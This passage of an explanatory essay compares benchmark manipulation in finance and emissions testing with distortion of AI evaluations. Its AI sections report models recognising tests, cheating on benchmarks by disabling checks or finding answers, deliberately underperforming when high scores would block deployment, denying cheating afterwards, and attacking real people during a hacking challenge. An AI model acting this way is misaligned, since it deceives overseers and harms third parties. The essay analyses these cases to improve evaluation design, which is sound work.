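The case also shows that detection depends on outside access to the model. LMArena could run its own comparison because Meta had published the weights. Users of a hosted model can test it, but they can't easily tell whether it is the version the evaluators saw. If a company uses a model only internally, nobody outside can retest it.

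### A proposed limit on capability

All of this would matter more if the stakes were higher, and some developers now want to raise them. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). These limits would create a series of gates, and a company whose model was just above one would have a strong reason to make it appear just below.

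OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 1/0.5, or 2.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text.

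A developer could make a model look less capable without changing the answers users get. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90% each time, for a perplexity of 1.11. The developer then adjusts it to spread its predictions more widely, so that the correct word gets only 60%. Its perplexity rises to 1.67, which makes it look much less capable. The correct word is still its first choice every time, so a user who always takes the most likely word gets the same answers, and c in the simple model is close to zero.

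Kaplan works for a competitor that would also be bound by the limits, so he has a stake in how companies define them. His objection about gaming doesn't depend on that stake, since anyone can check it. The objection applies more to this yardstick than to limits in general. A range of tests chosen and run by outsiders would be harder to game, though it would be more expensive and lead to more disputes about what the results mean.

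### How common distortion is, and what restrains it

Nobody has measured how often developers distort release evaluations. The methods that worked for closing prices and air monitors need far more data than AI releases provide. By early 2026, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Each company tests in its own way, changes its tests often and withholds many of the details. No court has identified a set of known cases, either. The examples here came to light because of a public mistake, a published model or an outside reviewer with unusual access, so they are weak evidence of how common distortion is.

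A useful study would have independent experts repeat the same tests on models that are already public, with several times the original effort, and compare the scores with those reported at release. Consistently higher scores would suggest that developers had tested too weakly. They would not show whether the weak testing was deliberate, and testing methods invented after the release would explain part of the gap.

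Staff are one of several forces that work against distortion. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and the policy promises them an anonymous way to report breaches and protection from retaliation. All staff with regular clearance saw the full reports until July 2026, when the company narrowed the group because it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. Employees who compared the two versions of the August report could have noticed that the public one was more confident. The public learned of the difference through METR.

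Outside evaluators have no product to sell, but they depend on the developer for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic's research speed, but that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, although METR's willingness to contradict the August report suggests that its influence was limited here.

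Even a test run by outsiders can depend on the developer's word. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked the company to complete a checklist of assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A false answer could also have increased METR's confidence.

Concern for reputation didn't prevent the Llama 4 case, but the embarrassment may discourage other developers from publishing a score for a version other than the one they release. Reputation is a weaker restraint when outsiders can't repeat the test. It can also discourage honesty. Anthropic's disclosure about its missing filters led to a headline about 133 million conversations, and a company that had never looked for the gap would have avoided that headline.

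California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a major product, although a finding that it had misled the public would also harm it in other ways. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption probably protects most lenient readings of ambiguous results, including many where a disinterested assessor would have reached the opposite conclusion.

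## When the model itself can recognise the test

An AI model may respond differently to a test than to a customer if something in the questions gives the test away. This can happen even if the developer wants an accurate result. Reading a share price, by contrast, doesn't change it. Eric Wanger had to push AltiGen's price up himself, and anyone who wanted cleaner air on monitored days had to arrange it.

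Volkswagen's diesel cars are a close precedent. Their software looked for patterns in steering and timing typical of laboratory emissions tests, in which a car's wheels turn on rollers, and switched the engine to a cleaner setting when it found them. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the EPA took action in 2015. The legal term for such software is a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to any AI system that detects a test, secretly changes its behaviour and gets a better result than it would in use. A model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test is not a defeat device.

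The cars didn't need to know the date of a test. A surprise inspection in the same laboratory would have produced the same clean result. So the second premise of the explanation, that the measured party knows in advance when it will be tested, is too strict. The party only needs to be able to recognise a test and react at once.

Someone had to design Volkswagen's software, but Ferrara argues that an AI model can acquire the equivalent during training without anyone intending it. In that case, investigators will find no record of anyone planning it.

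### How well models tell tests from use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out tasks.

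*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they depend heavily on the method. For example, every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

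A score of 0.8 can be enough to make a model look safer in testing than it is in use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which gives that score. It misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. Testers will see it misbehave 2% of the time and users 8%. If a later version recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise unchanged, testers will see only 0.5%, which looks like an improvement, while users will still see 8%.

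Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, provided the models answer honestly. A model's written reasoning can understate recognition, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in every model it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity alone.

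### Where the suspicion comes from

Some of this awareness develops while a company is training a model to be more capable. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a stage of reinforcement learning that o3, a reasoning model, went through before any safety training. They looked at its runs on alignment tests, which test a model's conduct rather than its skill. The model wrote that it might be in such a test in 2% of these runs at the start of the stage and 20.6% by the end.

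The company had not trained the model on alignment tests. The model never suspected an alignment test when it was taking a test of skill, so its suspicion was not indiscriminate. But it reasoned more about grading and oversight on both kinds of test, and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this increase, because it also occurred in a test where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

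Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, and working out how the grader operates often helps. A model could learn to do this on coding problems and carry it over to tests of conduct.

### Cheating on tests of skill

If models learn to pursue scores, we should expect them to do so even when nobody is testing their conduct. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, searched its old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman (2025) of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. The rates they found are lower bounds because their search may have missed some cases.

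| Test | What the models did | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting a known flaw) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, for instance, and none succeeded.

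CAISI's instructions were partly to blame. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, they did not forbid models from looking up Cybench answers or require them to use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench. A model that crashes a server when told to make it unresponsive may simply have taken the instruction literally.

Unclear rules don't explain all cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers hacking tasks with a defined scope and rules. Every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, the models often didn't admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

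### The October replays

In July 2026, the same institute gave several models a hacking challenge with live internet access. It found that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the challenge, whom it described as simulated.

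In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 similar scenarios in a simulated environment, where the models could do no real damage. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for newer Anthropic models were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

All the models knew they were doing a hacking challenge, but they differed in whether they guessed its hidden purpose. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

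The low attack rates could therefore mean that the newer models are better behaved, or that they are better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects an alignment test. A successor with the same dispositions that suspected a test in 95% of runs would attack in only 3% of them, without necessarily behaving any better in real use.

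Counting only the runs without stated suspicion of a test doesn't help much, because only five of 100 runs would remain. Even if the model attacked in 45% of such runs, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no attacks in five. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those five without writing it down.

The models' written reasons offer some support for a real improvement. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, whereas Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But a model that expects its conduct to be judged has a reason to write that. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

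An experiment could better separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness and changed its safety-related behaviour. A developer could suppress those signs in Opus 5.5 and run the scenarios again. If the attacks returned, the good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test, although the intervention might have caused the attacks by disturbing something else. Outside testers usually can't do this because they lack access to the model's internals.

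A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in a real setting. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. If it attacked because it thought there was no victim, the 32% rate overstates how often it would attack real people.

Mythos 5's belief that its victim was simulated looks more like an excuse. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the original incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the victim was a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time it resumed the task. The invalid reasons it gave were also all for thinking that the person was simulated.

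### A habit of pleasing graders, or a plan to be released

A trader who pushes up a closing price wants the payment that depends on it. It's much less clear that a model wants to be released. Training may have given it a habit of doing whatever seems likely to satisfy a grader, regardless of what happens afterwards. Or the model may want to be in use, and distort the tests that could prevent it. These two possibilities lead to different predictions.

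| | Habit of pleasing graders | Plan to be released |
|---|---|---|
| Where distortion appears | Wherever the work looks graded | In tests that could affect release |
| Score on a test of hacking skill | As high as possible | Low enough to look safe |
| Conduct in a test of alignment | Good, if the model guesses what graders want | Good |
| After release | Continues when something looks graded | Largely stops, unless withdrawal is a threat |

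Good conduct in an alignment test is consistent with both columns, so the October replays can't distinguish between them. Tests of hacking skill are more useful because a high score can delay a release or bring stricter safeguards. The cheating that CAISI and the UK institute found was aimed at raising scores, whereas a model cheating to look safe enough to release would lower them.

The same is true of the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They already had a way to work out the required answers, but wrongly believed that the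 scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They went to great lengths to pass the test, even though passing would make them look more dangerous.

METR's conclusion about motive rests on what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't question the main model involved. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

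Some of o3's reasoning also suggests a very short time horizon. In one scenario, while considering how to answer a safety board, it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." Reasoning about graders continues after release, but it becomes rare. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Anthropic took a similarly benign view of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that often recognised tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026), the company compared the model to people, who also behave better when they think someone is watching. The company may be right about the motive, but a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched is still a problem if it will often work unobserved.

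The best evidence for a plan comes from another test of o3. In the first version, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In the second, a score below the threshold would block it. During capability training, awareness of the test rose significantly in the first version but not in the second. In the first version, the finished model deliberately did badly or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at the end of capability training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment or for the model's abilities were at least part of the reason.

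A habit of seeking high scores doesn't easily explain why a model would deliberately give up points. But the difference in awareness could also arise because a warning that good answers will block deployment is odd and looks like a trap, while the reverse warning gives the model no reason to do anything except answer well. Because o3 was told what was at stake, the test shows that a model can respond to a release rule when someone describes it, but not that models look for such rules in ordinary tests.

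A capable model with a plan might also leave little evidence. In its work on sabotage, UK AISI notes that sophisticated models might act only when confident of success, and that its methods might miss this behaviour.

On present evidence, though, habit explains more of what models do. If so, their distortion will concentrate wherever they detect grading. Much of it will still appear just before release, because developers run many of their tests then. But unlike the pressure on a developer, it won't be greater when a test result is closer to a threshold. Nor will it depend on whether the release is final.

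### A surprise date doesn't disguise the test

The EPA had good reason to stop publishing its monitoring calendar, since someone planning around the monitors can't easily tell from the air alone which days are monitored. A model, however, can look for clues in the conversation itself. In the earlier example, it recognises 80% of tests whether they take place on an announced Monday or a random Thursday, so testers still see misbehaviour 2% of the time, while users see it 8% of the time.

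Making the test look more like real use changes the result. If the model suspected only 20% of tests, the same as its rate of false alarms, testers would also see 8%. This is sometimes achievable. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company, and the models they tested couldn't reliably tell the transcripts from real ones. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, which is therefore more reassuring than the same result from an obvious test. Their result may become less reassuring as newer models get better at spotting the difference.

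Realism can also conflict with safety. The July hacking challenge was realistic partly because it had a real internet connection, and the people Mythos 5 targeted were real too. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. In the October replays, which used simulated websites, most of the models questioned in more than half of their runs whether the sites were real.

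## Averaging windows

Basing a payment on the average of several readings makes it more expensive to distort, as long as each reading needs its own push. Suppose the trader in the earlier example holds a contract that pays out on the average of n closing prices, not just Friday's. Pushing one close up by a penny now raises the average by only 1/n of a penny, so it earns Q/n, but it costs as much as before. The best push on each close falls from Q/c to Q/(nc). The average rises by the same amount, and the trader's profit is

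Q × Q/(nc) − n × ½c(Q/(nc))² = Q²/2nc.

With Q = £1 million per penny, c = £2 million per penny squared and five closes, the trader pushes each close by 0.1p. The contract pays £0.1 million more and the five pushes cost £0.05 million in total, leaving a profit of £0.05 million. With a single close, the profit was £0.25 million.

A fixed cost for each push makes averaging much more effective. Each of the five pushes adds only £0.01 million to the profit, so a cost of £0.02 million per push would stop them all. The same cost would do little to deter a trader who could earn £0.25 million from a single push.

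Averaging protects a gate less well. The cheapest way for a trader to lift the average by d pence and win a fixed prize is to lift each of the n closes by d, at a total cost of n × ½cd². For a £1 million prize, it is worth making up a shortfall of up to 1p with a single close, or up to 0.45p with five. Reducing that limit to 0.1p would take 100 closes.

### One push, many readings

If a push on Monday keeps the price up all week, the trader pays for it once and all five closes rise. The profit is then Qx − ½cx² again, the best push is half a penny, and the trader earns £0.25 million, the same as without averaging.

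Between these extremes, the number of separate pushes matters more than the number of readings. If an administrator records 300 prices, one per second, and each push lasts a minute, five pushes cover the whole window, so the average protects only as well as five readings would.

Some averages don't reduce the incentive at all, because each reading counts in more than one average. The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results help set how much capital the banks need. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 for changes that include averaging the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). One stated aim of the changes is to make capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Averaging should do that, but a bank that distorted one year's result in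 its favor would gain half as much in each of two years, so its total gain would be the same. The three-year average for air pollution works the same way, since each reading counts in three successive averages.

### The five-minute currency fix

The 4pm currency fix is the best-documented case of lengthening an averaging window. After the chat-room scandal, the Financial Stability Board recommended extending the window from one minute to five, and the administrator did so on 15 February 2015. Evans and colleagues studied the effects for the FCA, using order records from one of the trading platforms that supply prices to the fix. The records run from 2012 to 2017, with a gap in 2015–2016, and show which of 838 firms placed each order.

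Before the change, exchange rates tended to move in one direction leading up to the fix and partly reverse afterwards. Evans and colleagues compared average prices in the 15 minutes before the fix, during the fix, and in the 15 minutes after it. They found significant reversals in most quarters from 2012 to 2014, but generally none from 2015 onwards.

The longer window may have helped by making it less profitable to push the price, or by giving a surge of honest orders more time to subside. But dealers had already changed their behaviour. After Bloomberg first reported the collusion in June 2013, the dealers that regulators later fined cut their trading around the fix by about a fifth. Smaller dealers moved some of their trading from the minutes before the fix into the fix itself. Evans and colleagues don't say which of these made the reversals disappear. They found that the fix was no closer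 to the day's average price after the window changed than before.

They tested the window's effect on manipulation separately, with simulated prices. They generated a price series that wandered at random, replaced five prices with much more erratic ones, and measured how far the fix moved. The outliers had about half as much effect with a five-minute window as with a one-minute window. But the effect was below one basis point in both cases, because the fix uses medians and a few extreme prices hardly change a median. The simulation also assumes that an outlier doesn't affect later prices, so it leaves out a lasting push on the price, which averaging does least to reduce.

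Lengthening the window from one minute to five made it harder for funds to trade at the fix. A fund that follows an index valued at the 4pm rate wants to exchange currency at exactly that rate, and its tracking error is the difference between the price it gets and the fix. If the exchange rate moves at random, the typical distance it moves grows with the square root of time, so it is about 2.2 (√5) times as large over five minutes as over one. Tracking error rose by about the same factor in simulations by Evans and colleagues.

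The real increase was larger. The study's summary puts it at two to five times for the largest currencies, but its detailed figures are higher for two of them. The typical error for the pound against the dollar rose from 0.81 basis points in the three months before the change to 6.71 in the three months after. On a $100 million trade, the error rose from about $8,000 to $67,000, although it can favour the fund. The error for the Australian dollar rose elevenfold. Splitting an order into five trades would reduce the error by about 60%, but smaller participants could not split their orders that far because the platform's minimum trade was one million pounds, euros or Australian dollars.

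Spreading trade over a longer window can also make the price cheaper to push at each moment. If the fix attracted the same total volume over five minutes as it had over one, and c fell in proportion, five pushes would together cost no more than one had before, and the longer window would achieve nothing. The actual change was much smaller. In the pound and the Australian dollar, the volume on offer at the best prices fell by a little over a fifth compared with midday trading, and a typical trade moved the price about 25% further over the next second, which suggests that c fell by about a fifth. If each minute needed its own push, a manipulator's profit would then fall to about a quarter of what it was, instead of a fifth.

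### Complaints that trading became predictable

A longer window also gives other traders more time to notice a large order. Dealers increasingly use algorithms that split an order into small trades over the five minutes. A fast trader who sees steady buying in the first minute can expect four more minutes of it, buy ahead of the dealer and sell at a higher price. Pragma Securities, a trading technology firm, argued that the change had made the fix unusually predictable and easier to exploit, according to FX Markets' *WM/Reuters window is more open to exploitation*.

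Evans and colleagues found some support for this. After the change, trading was more even across the window, high-frequency traders were more active in it, and prices moved further after their trades. FX Markets' *Wider fix window raised costs for buy side* reports that another firm, NewChange FX, estimated that the cost of dealing at the fix had risen by a third on average and by as much as 60% for some currencies. By contrast, Evans and colleagues found that the gap between traders' actual prices and the market midpoint had not risen for the pound or the Australian dollar, but that measure leaves out tracking error, which is a large part of what a fund would complain about.

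These costs could eventually weaken the fix's protection against manipulation. One trading service already matches buyers with sellers before the fix and lets them trade at whatever rate it sets. Its customers rely on the fix but contribute no trades to it. If many others did the same, the rate would be based on fewer trades and be easier to manipulate.

In 2021 the fix's owner, Refinitiv, considered lengthening the window again, and a competitor launched a benchmark with a 20-minute window. According to Reuters' *Refinitiv examines changes to key daily FX fixing window*, some users wanted a longer window so that large orders would be harder to detect. Vanguard's head of currency trading replied that a large order will affect the price in any window, and that spreading some orders over several days works better. Refinitiv also wanted the fix to remain a price for a specific time. A fund that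 values its shares at their 4pm prices needs the 4pm exchange rate, and an average over the whole afternoon might be hard to manipulate but wouldn't give the fund that rate. The window is still five minutes long.

### Weighting trades by size

An administrator also has to decide how much each trade should count. Suppose nine honest traders each buy 1,000 shares at 100p, and a manipulator buys ten shares at 110p. If every trade counts equally, the average is 101p, and the manipulator has overpaid by £1 to move it by a penny. If trades count in proportion to their size, the ten shares move the average by about a hundredth of a penny. To move it by a penny, the manipulator would have to buy 1,000 shares at 110p and overpay by £100.

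In Duffie and Dworczak's model of benchmark design, the best method based on transactions is a volume-weighted average in which a trade's weight grows with its size up to a cap. With a cap of 1,000 shares, someone who bought 9,000 shares at 110p would move the average by only a penny. Without the cap, the average would rise to 105p. The manipulator might avoid the cap by splitting the purchase into nine trades, unless the administrator can tell that they came from the same trader.

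*Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the client's side. It cites a company that agreed to exchange $3.5 billion for pounds with HSBC at the fix and later alleged that the bank had manipulated the rate with its own trades. In the paper's model, a client asks a dealer to supply some shares, and the dealer buys them in the market over several periods. The client can see prices and volumes but not which trades are the dealer's. The question is which price the client should agree to pay.

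Suppose the dealer has to supply 100,000 shares, and other people trade 100,000 in each half of the day. Each share costs 100p, plus 1p for every 50,000 that the dealer buys in that half. The dealer can split the purchases evenly or leave three-quarters of them until the second half.

| | Even split | Three-quarters in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer's cost | £101,000 | £101,250 |
| Client pays the second-half price | £101,000 | £101,500 |
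| Client pays the day's volume-weighted average | £101,000 | £101,083 |

A contract based on the closing price rewards the dealer for buying late, because this raises the client's payment by more than it raises the dealer's costs. Under a contract based on the volume-weighted average price, the same tactic loses the dealer £167, because other people's trades dilute its effect on the payment. The dealer then does best by trading in proportion to the market's volume.

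A price agreed in advance would be impossible to manipulate, but the dealer would bear the risk of a market move and would charge for it. Baldauf and colleagues show that the volume-weighted average is the best contract if the dealer's purchases move the price only temporarily and the dealer can predict volumes, and that it is close to the best if these conditions nearly hold. If purchases move the price permanently, early buying raises every later price, and averaging gives less protection.

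### Mean or median

The 4pm fix is the midpoint of two medians rather than an ordinary average, and it uses no volume weights. A median ignores extreme readings, but Hernando-Veciana shows that whether this protects against manipulation depends on how much it costs to move a reading.

The table assumes five identical prices and a manipulator who wants to raise the benchmark by a penny. In the first row, c is still £2 million per penny squared, while in the second, moving a price costs £1 million however far it moves.

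| Cost of a push | Cheapest way to raise the mean | Cheapest way to raise the median |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with its size | All five prices by 1p: £5 million | Three prices by 1p: £3 million |
| Same for any size | One price by 5p: £1 million | Three prices by 1p: £3 million |

The mean is harder to distort than the median when large changes to a reading cost more than small ones. The median is harder to distort when the cost depends only on how many readings are changed. When both kinds of cost are significant, Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed mean works best, at least if the prices would all be equal without manipulation. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. The larger the fixed cost of changing a reading, the more readings it should drop.

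This casts doubt on the tiny effects in the simulations of the currency fix. A median is best at handling random outliers. A dealer who understood the formula would instead push more than half of the sampled prices slightly, as the colluding dealers could have done by trading together for most of the old one-minute window. The simulations therefore show the effect of stray trades better than that of deliberate manipulation. Evans and colleagues warn that their method doesn't cover every kind of manipulation.

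They also found that the median is a noisy estimate of the average price during the window. Trimmed means, and means that replace the most extreme prices with less extreme ones, were almost as resistant to outliers and much more precise. Both studies therefore suggest that a currency benchmark should use something between a mean and a median.

### Averages for bank scores

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values for most of the figures behind a bank's score (BusinessLIVE, *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules*, 2024). This would make window dressing much less worthwhile.

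The more often a bank takes readings, the less it gains from a brief cut. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 12% for the last day of the year, its reported figure falls by 12% under a year-end rule, by 1% with an average of 12 month-end figures, and by 0.03% with a daily average. A bank could still get the full 12% reduction from month-end figures by shrinking 12 times a year, on dates it knows in advance, just as polluters could follow the published monitoring calendar. With daily figures, it would have to keep its derivatives 12% lower all year, which would not be a distortion because the surcharge is supposed to encourage banks to be smaller.

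The banking industry has objected to both the principle and the details. The IIF (2024), a trade group for financial firms, denied that the Basel proposal rested on robust evidence of window dressing. That denial is hard to reconcile with the unusually large year-end drops among banks just below a threshold. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, several American trade associations asked the Federal Reserve to average privately traded derivatives from monthly values instead of daily ones. Researchers found the clearest window dressing in these derivatives, so the choice between monthly and daily values could determine how well the rule works.

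Banks currently cut back at the end of the year, which can make short-term secured loans scarce and expensive. The new averaging rules could reduce this disruption but also leave banks with less room on their balance sheets for such business, according to *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*.

On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing, along with a consultation on the rest of the scoring method. The United States hasn't finished its own rules. The Federal Reserve's March proposal includes averages and smaller steps between surcharge levels, which would reduce the benefit of ending up just below a threshold. On 1 December its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the Fed expected to finalise the surcharge rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal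 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### Averaging tests of AI models

Testers often run an AI evaluation many times because a model's answers vary between runs. If a single run has a typical random error of eight points, the average of 16 runs has an error of two. But averaging doesn't reduce a distortion that is introduced once and affects every run. A developer that has trained its model on the test questions benefits in every run, just as a trader who moves a price on Monday distorts the whole week's average if the price stays there. Repeating the laboratory test on a Volkswagen diesel would have produced a clean reading each time, because the car's software detected the test and lowered emissions.

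Repetition can make a distorted result more convincing. In the earlier example, a model misbehaved in 8% of real conversations but only 2% of tests. Testers who saw one case of misbehaviour in 50 runs couldn't rule out a true rate of 8%. After 100 cases in 5,000 runs, they would be 95% confident that the rate was between 1.6% and 2.4%, although the rate in real conversations would still be 8%.

Taking more readings makes distortion harder only if the readings differ enough that each one takes new work to distort. The simplest way to ensure this is to use different tasks, since a model trained on the answers to one set of questions gains nothing on an unrelated set. But if a hundred tasks share the same giveaway, such as an obviously fictional company, they may amount to little more than one reading for a model that recognises the giveaway.

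Testing on several dates helps against a distortion that takes effort to maintain, such as a safeguard that a developer turns on for testers but can't afford to run for every customer. It helps less against under-elicitation, which a developer can repeat without extra effort. Averaging scores over time is also misleading when models are improving. Suppose four successive models score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test of a dangerous ability, and the threshold is 45. The newest model is over the threshold, but the average is 35.

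For this reason, testers should compare different versions of a model instead of averaging them. If the version submitted for evaluation does much worse on a dangerous task than versions from shortly before and after it, testers should look for an explanation in that version or its test. Comparing the tested version with the released one would have exposed the gap between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick before the company advertised the higher score.

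Evaluators are most independent when they design their own tests and decide how much effort to put in. They are less independent if they all depend on the developer for the same information. If the developer gives five evaluators the same false assurance about which model they are testing, that one statement distorts all five results. Independence is expensive because each evaluator needs its own experts, computing time and secure access to an unreleased model. Running the evaluations one after another would also delay the release.

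The evaluators' results then have to be combined into a single judgement. Deceiving an evaluator probably takes a lot of work, but causing a large error may take little more work than causing a small one. If so, Hernando-Veciana's result would favour the median. Suppose five evaluators would honestly put a model's success rate on a dangerous task at 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. If the developer deceives the first one into reporting zero, the mean falls from 50% to 42%, but the median stays at 50%.

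### When one failure is enough

The median protects against one deceived evaluator by ignoring outliers, but that means it also ignores one evaluator who finds something the others missed. Suppose four teams can't get a model to help with a biological weapon, and a fifth finds a prompt that works every time. The median success rate is zero and the mean is 20%, but an attacker who finds the same prompt will get help every time.

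For dangerous abilities, the highest credible result is often more informative than any average. Using it also makes distortion harder, because a developer that wants a low score would have to distort every evaluation. But it produces more false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so. Testers can rerun a test that raised an alarm to see whether the result holds up, without averaging it with the other nine.

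Averages can also make rare failures seem negligible. Claude Mythos 5.1 had an attack rate of 0.3% in the October replays. A model carrying out 10,000 similar tasks at that rate would attempt about 30 attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one attempt could do and whether anyone would stop it, which the average doesn't measure.

American air-quality rules deal with a similar problem by limiting the 98th percentile of daily pollution levels as well as the annual average, so a county can't offset its worst days with clean ones. A release rule for AI could likewise judge a model's ordinary conduct by an average but treat a confirmed severe failure separately.

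## Randomized timing

An overseer can make a measurement harder to prepare for by randomly choosing when to measure, what to measure, or which past decisions to audit. Examples include surprise kitchen inspections, exams with unseen questions, and tax audits.

Suppose the trader in the earlier example holds a contract that pays out on one of the week's five closing prices, which the exchange draws at random after the week ends. Pushing Monday's close up by a penny now has a one in five chance of earning Q, so it earns Q/5 on average but costs as much as before. For a trader who cares only about average profit, this is the same problem as a contract on the average of all five closes, so the trader again pushes each close up by 0.1p and makes £0.05 million. This equivalence holds for any number of closes.

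The draw also has the same weaknesses as the average. If a push on Monday keeps the price up all week, it raises whichever close the exchange draws. With a fixed prize of £1 million, the trader will still make up a shortfall of up to 0.45p.

Everyone else is worse off with the draw, because a single close is noisier than an average. If honest closes typically miss the share's value by 1p and their errors are independent, the average of five misses by about 0.45p, while a randomly drawn close misses by 1p. An exchange that already has all five prices should therefore average them.

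Random timing is more useful when each reading is expensive. The EPA estimated that running an air monitor every day cost about twice as much as running it every sixth day. A monitor that ran on one day in six, drawn at random and kept secret, would take no more readings than one on the published calendar. But a polluter would have to cut emissions every day to be sure of a cleaner reading, which would make the air cleaner. The EPA has stopped posting its calendar, but if a monitor still runs every sixth day, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest.

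### When surprise inspections work best

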